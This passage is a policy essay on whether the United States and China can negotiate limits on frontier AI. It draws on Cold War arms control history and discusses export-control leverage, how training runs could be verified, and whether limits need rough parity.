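Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, writing in October 2026, also want the United States to use pressure, but to get an agreement that binds both countries. They expect China to refuse permanent second place, so they conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Chips are the obvious target, since China still depends on American computing power.

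In March 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched recent American ones, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that international collaboration was the rational response. They still want a joint arrangement, but they now think getting one may require a threat.

McGuire expects China to negotiate seriously once it gives up hope of catching up. Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse any deal that makes second place permanent. They disagree about the value of mutual restraint to China, which is 3 in the table above. If restraint from behind is worth only 1 to Beijing, racing alone is still better at 2, even with the export controls in force. Washington could increase the pressure until racing is worth less than 1, or offer a deal that is worth more.

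The two countries could make the deal worth more by limiting how capable AI can become instead of how fast it improves. Agreeing to improve their models at the same slow rate would preserve the gap, while a common ceiling near the current American level would let China catch up before both stop. The United States would then lose its lead, so an American government that valued the lead above everything else would refuse.

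Washington must also be able to withdraw a threat of this kind. If China expects the controls to stay whatever it does, it gains no relief by agreeing to a limit. McGuire's rule that talks must exclude export controls makes this harder, because it removes the most obvious thing Washington could offer. His reason is that China would otherwise use safety talks to bargain for chips. Thorbecke would also keep the talks separate from the economic contest, but for a different reason: "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips."

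Washington could also supply chips in small amounts and stop if China misbehaves. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips a sharp break in American strategy. It argued that selling millions could disrupt the AI race, but that limited sales, with each shipment used as leverage, would matter far less. Even limited sales would strengthen the Chinese developers who receive the chips.

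### Holding the lead without exploiting it

*Before parity*, an essay China Books Review published the month before the May 2026 summit, recommends "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation". It responds to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws that the company limited access to it. The essay warns the United States against rushing to exploit a lead that is probably temporary, and against cooperating too early. It interprets the nuclear record quite differently from McGuire, concluding that credible talks on governance and control must wait until China has comparable capabilities.

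In the meantime, it would have the two governments agree on a few principles. The United States would restate its red lines against attacks on civilian infrastructure and its own commitment not to carry out such attacks. When a new American model crossed a defined threshold above the state of the art, the United States would give defenders time to catch up, and China would promise the same restraint if one of its models overtook the American ones. The two countries would declare a joint interest in keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and other non-state actors, with stronger hardware safeguards. Deeper engagement would depend on measurable changes in China's behavior in cyberspace.

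The essay also describes an offer the United States could make in exchange for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's engineers would use Mythos to test the code of important Chinese firms on a negotiated list, with a cap on how much they could use the model. China would get some protection from the American lead without getting the model itself.

This is easier to imagine than McGuire's bargain, since neither country would have to stop building AI. It also accounts for a danger that McGuire largely ignores. According to the essay, the further behind China thinks it is, the more incentive it has for sabotage. A 24-month lead might make Beijing more willing to sign a treaty or more willing to attack American data centres, and McGuire doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

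### How large a lead export controls can buy

Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the Biden administration tried to create as wide a lead as possible by steadily tightening limits on chips. Trump later reversed a restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip, which the paper interprets partly as an admission that China had effective leverage of its own, from licences for critical raw materials to antitrust investigations. China's ability to retaliate makes American pressure less effective.

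In November 2026 Washington moved against one of the loopholes McGuire had named, the renting of American chips through overseas data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going into data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the government sees a risk that chips will be diverted. The rule took effect on November 19, so it is too early to know how it has affected the gap.

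Rhodium Group has estimated what two different policies would do to the ratio between the compute installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese firms:

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell China access to American compute | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

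Without strict enforcement, the 2027 ratio in the second scenario would be 6 to 1, so the controls double it. If the compute used in frontier training grows fourfold a year and the whole gap comes from compute, doubling the ratio adds six months to the lead, taking it from eight months to 14. To reach the 18 to 24 months McGuire wants, the controls would have to multiply the ratio by roughly three to six. This calculation is crude, since the gap also depends on talent, smuggling and copying, but it suggests that McGuire's estimate is optimistic for the near term.

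The lead could also be temporary. With strict controls and fast growth in Chinese chip production, the 2030 ratio is 5 to 1, no better than if Washington sells access and Chinese production grows slowly. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, has argued that tighter controls would speed up China's effort to make its own chips. If he is right, Washington could wait too long and negotiate after its leverage has peaked. Rhodium Group thinks Washington probably won't commit fully to either strict controls or selling access, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation.

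### Did Reagan's build-up bring the Soviets to terms?

Among Cold War cases, Ronald Reagan's presidency seems to fit the argument for leverage best. American military spending rose by more than a third in real terms between 1980 and 1985. In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against missiles. In 1987 the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, on terms close to an American proposal it had rejected in 1981.

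Missiles in Europe gave Washington something specific to trade. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate limits on them and on the Soviet SS-20s. When the first American missiles reached West Germany in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. But in January 1985, two months before Mikhail Gorbachev took power, Moscow agreed to return. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

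The wider competition also seems to have weighed on Gorbachev. Before his summit with Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, he told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would lose a new round of the arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline and the cost of competing with richer rivals pushed Soviet leaders towards retreat. They give more weight to long-term decline than to Reagan's budgets.

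The timing of the Soviet concessions is hard to explain by the American build-up alone. Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko faced much the same pressure between 1981 and early 1985 and did not make the concessions Gorbachev later made. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued in 1994 that Soviet military spending had stayed roughly constant through the 1980s, so Reagan had not forced Moscow into a ruinous attempt to keep up. They attributed the concessions to Gorbachev's domestic reforms and his different idea of security.

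Some of what Gorbachev did is hard to explain as a response to pressure. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 while the Americans continued theirs, and in 1988 he announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops. At Reykjavik he insisted on limits to SDI, Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped this demand as a condition for an agreement on intermediate-range missiles, after Soviet scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, had argued against letting SDI block disarmament. By then, American military budgets were falling in real terms.

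The build-up probably helped produce the INF Treaty, mainly because NATO's missiles could be traded away, but the treaty also required a Soviet leader with other reasons to settle. This is better evidence for Goldstein and Salib's approach than for McGuire's, since NATO combined its threat with an offer to limit the same weapons. SDI was closer to export controls as McGuire would use them, because Reagan would not bargain it away. It helped prevent a deal at Reykjavik, though the two sides still signed the INF Treaty a year later.

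McGuire reports that Chinese military strategists blame Soviet concessions in arms control for contributing to the Soviet Union's decline. If that view is common in Beijing, American pressure could make a deal look more like the start of a defeat to Chinese leaders. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts an exchange in which its writer told a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination, and the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

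## The case that AI cannot be counted and inspected as missiles were

Sceptics think each side could secretly break a limit on AI, in which case neither shared fear nor an American lead would make it last. Satellites could count missile silos because silos took many months to build, stayed in place and had no civilian use. AI is software, which an engineer can copy to another building without anyone outside noticing, and the same model can draft contracts and help plan air strikes. The National Institute for Public Policy calls it a "category error" to apply arms control's methods of counting and capping weapons to a general-purpose technology, and thinks both Washington and Beijing made that error in the AI plans they published in July 2025.

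In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI has no ingredient that governments can withhold as easily as the scarce plutonium or enriched uranium a bomb needs. Chips come closest, but smuggling and China's efforts to make its own weaken control over them. Horowitz and Kahn add that even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually, so there is no obvious point at which to ban a training run.

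It is also unclear what an AI inspector would measure. Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that other experts can check against an objective standard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that no comparable measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Researchers are trying to understand how trained models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

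### What satellites and inspectors could see

The sceptics are right that nuclear verification began with things that were easy to see. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes two ways the superpowers checked compliance. Under some treaties, each side relied on its own satellites and presumably on spies. Under others, each side also declared the number, type and location of its weapons covered by the treaty, and the other side checked the declarations with satellites, on-site inspections and radar that tracked missile tests.

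The 1972 agreements relied on satellites alone for verification, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. A 1964 American proposal to freeze missile numbers had failed. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes the difference to satellites, which by 1972 could do much of what inspectors would have had to do in 1964. That is probably only part of the explanation, since a freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union far behind.

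The INF Treaty needed inspections as well as satellites, because the missiles it covered travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night. The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but American officials decided they could not accept the same terms because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The 1987 treaty instead let each side keep inspectors at the gates of one missile plant in the other's country. The Soviet plant made a permitted missile, the SS-25, that looked like the banned SS-20 from the outside. Inspectors used a sensor that could distinguish the two without revealing the SS-25's technical details. In the field, they could distinguish them by measuring neutrons, because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one.

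START I extended inspections to long-range missiles. Under New START, inspectors could pick a missile and count the warheads on it, while the host kept covers over the warheads to hide their design.

Baker finds no known major failure in the verification systems of INF, START and New START. They faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, though nobody can count the undetected ones. Earlier systems did fail. For example, Iraq nearly developed a bomb despite inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which then concentrated on the nuclear sites that governments declared. An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) list other features that affect how well verification works, including how much access inspectors have, whether they work for the rival or an independent body, and whether inspections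 happen automatically or only on request.

### The price of letting inspectors in

Fear of cheating cannot explain by itself why governments so rarely limit their weapons, because a government can always prove its good behaviour by opening its doors. Coe and Vaynman argue that the trouble is what else the visitors will see. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Their model therefore sets two requirements. Access must be good enough to deter cheating, and it must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. A deal with inspections is possible only if

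access needed to deter cheating ≤ access that is safe to give

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a limit is worth 10 points to each side. A government that cheats and gets caught loses those 10 points, and one that escapes detection gains *g*. If *d* is the chance of detection, cheating does not pay when

10*d* ≥ *g*(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ *g*/(*g* + 10)

| | Missile silos | Data centre |
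|---|---|---|
| Gain from undetected cheating (*g*) | 10 | 40 |
| Chance of detection needed to deter it | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of detection from satellites alone | 90% | 30% |
| Value to the rival of the secrets that inspectors would see | No inspectors needed | 15 |

A few extra silos would not change the balance much, and satellites would probably spot them, so the two sides can limit silos without letting inspectors in. A secret training run might bring a much larger advantage, and satellites cannot show what the chips in a data centre are doing. Inspectors might, for example, raise the chance of detection to 80% but also learn secrets worth 15 points to their government, which gets only 10 from the deal. The government that owns the data centre would expect the other side to exploit those secrets, so it would keep the inspectors out and there would be no deal. A deal would be possible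 if better equipment cut the value of the exposed secrets to 5 points.

Coe and Vaynman find that without this exposure, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The formula gives the same result, since a 99% chance of detection would deter cheating even if undetected cheating gained 990 points. On this account, a large prize in AI only means that inspectors need to see more, and the obstacle is what else they would see in the process. The size of the prize does not itself make verification hopeless, though people often assume it does.

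Under the model, some AI limits would probably be easier to check than others. Coe and Vaynman note that a cap of 100 warheads needs less monitoring than a cap of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter less to a country that already has 100. By the same reasoning, a high ceiling on training runs should be easier to verify than a complete moratorium. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to harm a closed government more than an open one, so China would probably give up more than the United States by accepting identical rules, though American AI companies would still expose their most valuable trade secrets.

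Their closest historical parallel to AI is aviation between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships without inspectors because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyard. They could not agree to limit air forces because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have watched the factories, but the British government feared that inspections would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

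One weakness of the theory is that the danger of exposure depends partly on who is judging it. Soviet missile plants were as secret in 1987 as in 1983, but by Coe and Vaynman's own account, Soviet political leaders had by then decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A change of leader may therefore make inspections seem possible for a technology that had seemed impossible to inspect.

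### The dead zone and the cartel

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that cooperation is difficult when outsiders can hardly tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones, because inspectors then have to look more closely. It is also difficult when the technology is used throughout much of the economy and the armed forces, because inspectors then see more unrelated secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the first problem raises the access that a deal needs, and the second lowers the access that a government can safely give. Where both problems are severe, there may be no level of access that is both sufficient and safe, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

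In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe argue that states let the International Atomic Energy Agency into their reactors because a reactor reveals little about a country's army or air force. To check a frontier model, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owners use it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI" that would cover such models.

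The argument is strongest against a treaty that bans military AI and permits civilian AI, since inspectors would have to tell the two apart. A ceiling on the size of training runs avoids that problem, because a run above the ceiling breaks the treaty whatever its purpose. But inspectors would still have to enter buildings full of commercial secrets and, in some cases, military ones.

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI itself. They cite long-range missiles and space rockets, which the superpowers deployed in much the same way in the early 1960s. Later the military put its missiles in hardened silos to protect them, while the civilian space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. Observers could then tell the two apart, although nobody had made these choices to help arms control.

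For AI, they want a cartel of leading states and companies to create such differences on purpose. Members would digitally watermark military systems, or run them on special hardware and isolated networks, and audit one another. They would supply advanced military AI only to countries that followed the same rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, attaches conditions to nuclear sales.

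Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join out of self-interest. Timber firms adopted a certification scheme because certified wood sold for more. American chemical companies supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because staying outside could have cost them $600 million a year in lost trade. Governments are large customers for AI, so they could offer similar rewards and impose similar costs.

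The cartel would do little about the dangers that make people want to limit frontier AI. A company could train a model of any size as long as the military version carried the right mark, and a government building a secret weapon could leave the mark off. The proposal also assumes that a secret lead would be brief and fairly small, and that the first country to build human-level AI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. Those assumptions are reasonable for drones and targeting software, but people who want a pacing deal want it mainly because they doubt the assumptions hold for the most capable systems.

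### What a training run gives away

Supporters of verification reply that the sceptics are describing finished models. Training one is a large industrial operation. The 100,000-chip training cluster in the earlier example would draw about 140 megawatts if each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. That is roughly the average demand of 100,000 American homes. The power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide, and the waste heat shows up in infrared images.

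Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), divide verification into three tasks: finding the chips, checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that the results of model evaluations are authentic. Ideally, they would tie permission to evidence that a model is safe, but the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for that, so they use the amount of compute in a training run as a stand-in.

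*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes finding chips by combining satellite images, inspections of suspect sites and records from the companies that supply data centres with specialised parts. Inspectors would compare buildings with their declared designs, as nuclear inspectors do, to look for hidden rooms that could hold a secret cluster. Governments could also track chips from the factory onwards and protect whistleblowers, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of these checks at once.

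To check what known chips are doing, an inspector has to confirm the size of a training run without seeing the model. Baker draws on a scheme by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, in which each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would check that the fingerprints matched the record, and re-run small parts of the training to confirm that the record was genuine. In principle, they could do this on the developer's premises, so that neither the model nor the data left the building.

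Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI hardware would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Rough calculations put the direct cost of inspections at or below what states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation. Most of the work would be in the preparation. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable checks that don't leak secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited system early so that they could expand it later, just as the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones.

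Even a good system would miss small projects. If a government spread the 100,000 chips over 100 sites, each site would draw 1.4 megawatts and be far less conspicuous than a single large one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that distributed training makes clusters harder to find by inspection, but says whistleblowers and chip tracking could still work. A hidden cluster of 5,000 chips would need about 580 days to reach 10^26 operations, which gives inspectors time to find it. But if better training methods cut the compute needed for the same capability to a third, the cluster would reach that capability in 193 days. The treaty would have to lower its ceiling regularly to keep the same protection, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

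### Three inspections or seven

When the superpowers tried to ban all nuclear tests, they argued, in effect, over how small a violation inspectors had to be able to catch. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

In autumn 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean discussed the number of inspections informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, without an interpreter. The Soviet side thought Washington would accept two to four a year, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. In December Nikita Khrushchev wrote to John F. Kennedy to accept what he took to be Dean's offer, and Kennedy had to correct him. Kuznetsov then told the disarmament conference in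 Geneva that Dean had offered three inspections and three automatic seismic stations. Dean (1963) addressed this claim in a letter to the head of the American arms control agency (*Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*).

The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported in March 1963 that the United States had lowered its demand to ten inspections and then to seven. The Soviet Union would not accept more than three. In July Khrushchev withdrew that offer, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty did not ban underground tests.

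Khrushchev said that more inspections would amount to spying. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, had cabled in July 1962 that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to find his missiles. But Thompson thought Khrushchev probably cared more about concealing his "relative weakness", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off fits this case awkwardly, because Khrushchev's secret was that there was less to find than the Americans might think.

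Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, begins with this dispute because no seismologist had calculated either number. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could live with. He then imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let a joint body monitor it. The agreement would not cap anything. Each side would simply get a warning of what the other was building, which Daley considers a weaker but more plausible bargain. Even then, he gives three warnings from arms control:

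- Evidence of compliance comes mixed with secrets. Records that show how much compute a company used may also show how it organises its research and how quickly its government could mobilise chips in a crisis.
- Better monitoring can mean better spying. AI tools that detect a forbidden run can also combine harmless-looking records with satellite images and job advertisements to work out a rival's plans, and can do so years later with data that seemed safe to share.
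- "Adequate" verification is a political settlement. A government's domestic opponents can present any conceivable way of cheating as proof that a treaty is worthless.

The last problem arose in the test ban debate. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but nobody knew how easily a cheat could do this in practice. Opponents of a ban assumed the easiest case, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of getting caught.

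Daley worries most that these problems worsen one another. Fear of spying leads a government to share less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Sceptics on the other side then demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. This could happen, but it is not inevitable. In the INF talks, better sensors helped American officials settle for less access than they had first demanded.

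Daley's own remedies resemble those sensors. Monitoring equipment would report only whether a country is complying, and the inspected side would be able to check what the equipment recorded. The two governments would also jointly test ways of cheating before taking up negotiating positions. Scientists from many countries did this for nuclear tests, but it took them two decades. Recent work has measured and reduced the leakage of secrets in six limited verification tasks, which is a long way from a system that would hold up against a hostile state.

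Timing is a further difficulty. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, it is too late to stop it. Monitoring would have to detect such a run while it is under way, and the two sides would need to have agreed beforehand on how to respond.

### Firms and models outside a two-state treaty

Washington and Beijing would have to bind private AI companies through national law, which has precedent. Chemical companies admit international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and private nuclear power plants do so under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A more recent essay in AI Frontiers suggests giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies in both countries. This would avoid the wait for new chip technology, but it would expose nearly everything those companies know. The plan could therefore work quickly if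 both governments were frightened enough to accept the exposure or trusted the auditors to report only violations.

Other countries matter too, since they host chips and data centres that American and Chinese companies can rent. Daley therefore treats his two-country agreement as a simplification, and Vaynman and Volpe think a bargain between two powers would leave out too many capable states and firms. France and China refused to sign the 1963 test ban and went on testing in the atmosphere, but the superpowers kept to it because neither country could soon match their arsenals. An AI agreement could likewise survive only while third countries stayed well behind, and they might catch up if the leaders slowed down.

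Inspectors cannot reach open-weight models once they are released, because anyone can download them. A ceiling on new training runs would leave every released model in use, and developers can add skills to these models with far less compute than it took to build them. The two governments could, however, agree to ban the release of weights for models above a certain level of capability. This rule would be easy to check because open releases are public, although neither government could rule out theft or a leak. China would probably give up more, since its companies rely heavily on open releases to win users abroad.

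## Whether limits require rough parity

Even a limit that inspectors could check might fail, because the country that is behind has little reason to accept terms that keep it there. People who think arms control requires rough parity point to the Soviet Union, which refused limits on strategic weapons while it was far weaker than the United States and accepted them once it had caught up. If the same holds for AI, China will not sign a serious limit until the capability gap has nearly closed, and export controls that widen the gap will delay a deal. McGuire, however, expects the controls to bring a deal sooner.

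The number of launchers on each side fits the parity claim well:

| US / Soviet forces at the end of the year | 1964 | 1969 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 907 / 180 | 1,054 / 1,053 | 1,054 / 1,547 |
| Submarine missiles | 320 / 72 | 656 / 221 | 656 / 503 |
| Bombers | 785 / 173 | 399 / 157 | 457 / 157 |
| All launchers | 2,012 / 425 | 2,109 / 1,431 | 2,167 / 2,207 |
| Warheads (approximate) | 4,700 / 800 | 5,000 / 1,800 | 7,900 / 2,600 |

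These are estimates, and other counts differ a little. According to the U.S. State Department, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union had 205 to 235 land-based launchers in mid-1964. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* gives 1,527 for October 1972.

The United States and the Soviet Union had almost the same number of land-based missiles when they opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in November 1969. By the time they signed in May 1972, their launcher totals were also about level. Their warhead counts were further from parity. The United States had about six times as many as the Soviet Union in 1964 and still had three times as many in 1972, because it had begun to put several on each missile.

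### Johnson's offer of a freeze

Lyndon Johnson gave Moscow an early chance to stop the arms competition when he suggested on January 21, 1964, that both sides "explore freezing the numbers and kinds" of their strategic bombers, missiles and missile defences. According to its own history of the Johnson years, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had first wanted to offer a 30% cut in bombers and missiles, but the rest of the government would not agree, and the freeze proposal came out of that disagreement.

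At the time, the United States had about 600 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union about 80. Both were still building, and American officials expected the talks to take three or four years, so the final numbers would have been higher. But any freeze in the mid-1960s would have left Moscow far behind. Moscow had already rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946, when it had no bomb.

In March the Soviet delegate in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, called the offer an excuse to concentrate on medium-range and tactical weapons, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Soviet Attack On Missile Freeze Plan*. He also complained that it would not reduce existing stockpiles or stop Britain from getting American Polaris missiles. In July a British minister told Parliament that there had been no progress "because the Russians still will not accept the proposal" (Hansard, 1964).

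Washington had not finished its own proposal. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Actions* from a meeting that June lists four unresolved questions, including how far to restrict research and prototype testing and which missile defences to count. In August the American delegation explained how it wanted to verify the freeze. It did not ask to verify existing stocks, which had been an obstacle in earlier talks, but the Soviet side still thought the plan involved too much inspection. Tsarapkin hinted in private that something might be possible if the Americans dropped their demand for inspectors, though he made no counter-offer.

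The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that Moscow would not accept measures that preserved American superiority. That was an American inference, and Tsarapkin's hint points to a different motive. The Soviet Union might have rejected the freeze because it was behind, because it did not want inspectors, or both.

The agency drafted an offer without inspectors, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. After Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, it wanted to propose a two-year halt to new sites for land-based missiles and missile defences, which each side would check by its own means. The government did not approve it at the time, so nobody learned how Khrushchev's successors would have answered.

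The United States was just as unwilling to accept a limit that hurt its own position. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had proposed that each side keep a small "nuclear umbrella" of missiles until the end of a general disarmament process. The Soviets never gave a number, but American officials thought they meant fewer than 100 missiles each. The Americans refused, partly because the plan would have ended their nuclear superiority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also warned that a proposed halt to making nuclear material for weapons might no longer favour the United States after 1965, because the gap in stockpiles would then narrow.

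The record from 1964 supports the claim that both governments, not just Moscow, judged a limit by the balance it would leave. The United States was ahead and refused a limit that would make the two sides equal, for much the same reason that the Soviet Union refused one that would leave it behind.

In a January 1966 message, Johnson renewed the freeze offer and added that he would explore "significant reductions" if it made progress (American Presidency Project). He pressed Moscow for a strategic arms agreement throughout his last two years in office (U.S. State Department). The Soviet Union increased its land-based missiles from 333 at the end of 1966 to 909 at the end of 1968. On July 1, 1968, Johnson announced that the two countries would soon begin talks. In *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, an ABC radio commentary that day, Downs (1968) argued that Soviet generals would never have approved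 the talks without a change in the military balance.

The Soviet Union gained by waiting. The agreement it signed in 1972 allowed it 1,618 land-based missile silos, about 20 times the number of missiles it had when President Johnson first proposed a freeze. A Chinese official who studied this history could reasonably conclude that the weaker side should refuse limits at first, build up, and negotiate later.

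### Unequal ceilings in 1972 and equal ones in 1974

The Interim Agreement of 1972 allowed the Soviet Union more of each type of launcher it counted. The Arms Control Association lists 1,054 silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, with starting levels of 656 American and 740 Soviet submarine launch tubes. That makes 1,710 American launchers and 2,358 Soviet ones, a Soviet advantage of 38%.

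The Soviet advantage shrinks once we count what the agreement left out. Adding bombers brings the totals to 2,167 for the United States and 2,515 for the Soviet Union, a Soviet advantage of only 16%. In warheads, the United States led three to one. It also had aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, and its British and French allies had nuclear submarines. A paper for NATO (1973) adds that the agreement barely limited missile quality, where the Americans were ahead. Each government could therefore tell its generals that the two sides had reached rough parity.

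Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, did not think these advantages would last. The Soviet Union would learn to put several warheads on each missile, and it had more missiles, many of them larger. In September 1972 the Senate voted 56 to 35 for his amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union.

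At Vladivostok in November 1974, Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to equal totals instead of continuing to trade more launchers for Moscow against more multiple-warhead missiles for Washington. Each side could have up to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. To reach this agreement, Brezhnev dropped his demand for limits on American aircraft based in Europe, and Ford dropped his demand for cuts to the largest Soviet missiles.

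The United States and the Soviet Union accepted equal ceilings even though their forces were unequal. At the end of 1974 the United States had about 2,100 launchers and the Soviet Union about 2,420, so the Americans could add 300 while the Soviets had to remove about 20. The United States led in missiles with multiple warheads. It had about 800, and the Soviet Union had barely begun to deploy them. The ceilings allowed Moscow to catch up, and it did, increasing the number of warheads on its land-based missiles from about 1,600 in 1974 to 5,000 in 1980.

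Americans then disagreed about whether parity still existed. In 1979 the United States had about 10,800 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,600, but the Soviet Union led by almost two to one on land-based missiles. *SALT II*, signed that year, again set an equal ceiling, at 2,250 launchers each. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes how the growth in Soviet land-based warheads led to a large American build-up meant to restore the balance. A country that is ahead overall can still feel behind if it worries most about the category where its rival leads.

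### Did parity cause the agreements?

The Soviet Union caught up only once, and several other things changed during the same years. Satellites had replaced inspectors by 1972, which removed the objection Tsarapkin had raised in private. China had tested a bomb in October 1964, and both superpowers worried about which country would test one next.

Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers signed the agreements of 1963, 1968 and 1972 to protect their joint dominance, and that equal numbers of weapons had little to do with it. On this account, both wanted to prevent a West German bomb, stop the spread of nuclear weapons and contain unrest among their own allies and citizens. The theory explains why they signed so much while Moscow was still far behind, which parity cannot explain.

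At the end of 1963 the United States had six times as many launchers as the Soviet Union, yet the two countries had set up the hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere that summer. McGuire attributes both agreements to the Cuban missile crisis, which had ended nine months earlier. In October 1963 the two powers supported a UN resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit. The following April, while Tsarapkin was rejecting the freeze, Khrushchev joined Johnson and the British prime minister in announcing cuts to the production of nuclear material. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency doubted that Khrushchev kept his word.

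Cameron recounts that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told the Senate that the test ban might increase American superiority, because the United States was better at the underground tests that remained legal. Moscow accepted the ban anyway, but the ban did not limit its missiles, so it could go on building them. The evidence therefore supports the parity claim only for limits on the main weapons themselves, since agreements about testing, communication and third countries did not have to wait for parity.

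It is also unclear when rough parity began. According to Cameron, John F. Kennedy understood by the summer of 1963 that an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. If an advantage counts only when someone can use it, the two powers already had rough parity in January 1964, yet Moscow still rejected a limit. Soviet leaders may have been less confident than Kennedy that their missiles would survive a first strike. Still, anyone who relies on the parity claim has to say whether it concerns numbers, as Jackson thought, or the ability to win a war.

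The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best-known case of rivals agreeing on openly unequal numbers. It limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan accepted the lowest share because it could not afford a building race with the United States, whose economy was much larger. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which left Japan strong in its own waters. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

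A defender of the parity rule could fairly reply that Japan did have rough parity close to home, where it mattered. But this reply comes close to defining parity as whatever both sides will sign, and under that definition no case could count against the rule.

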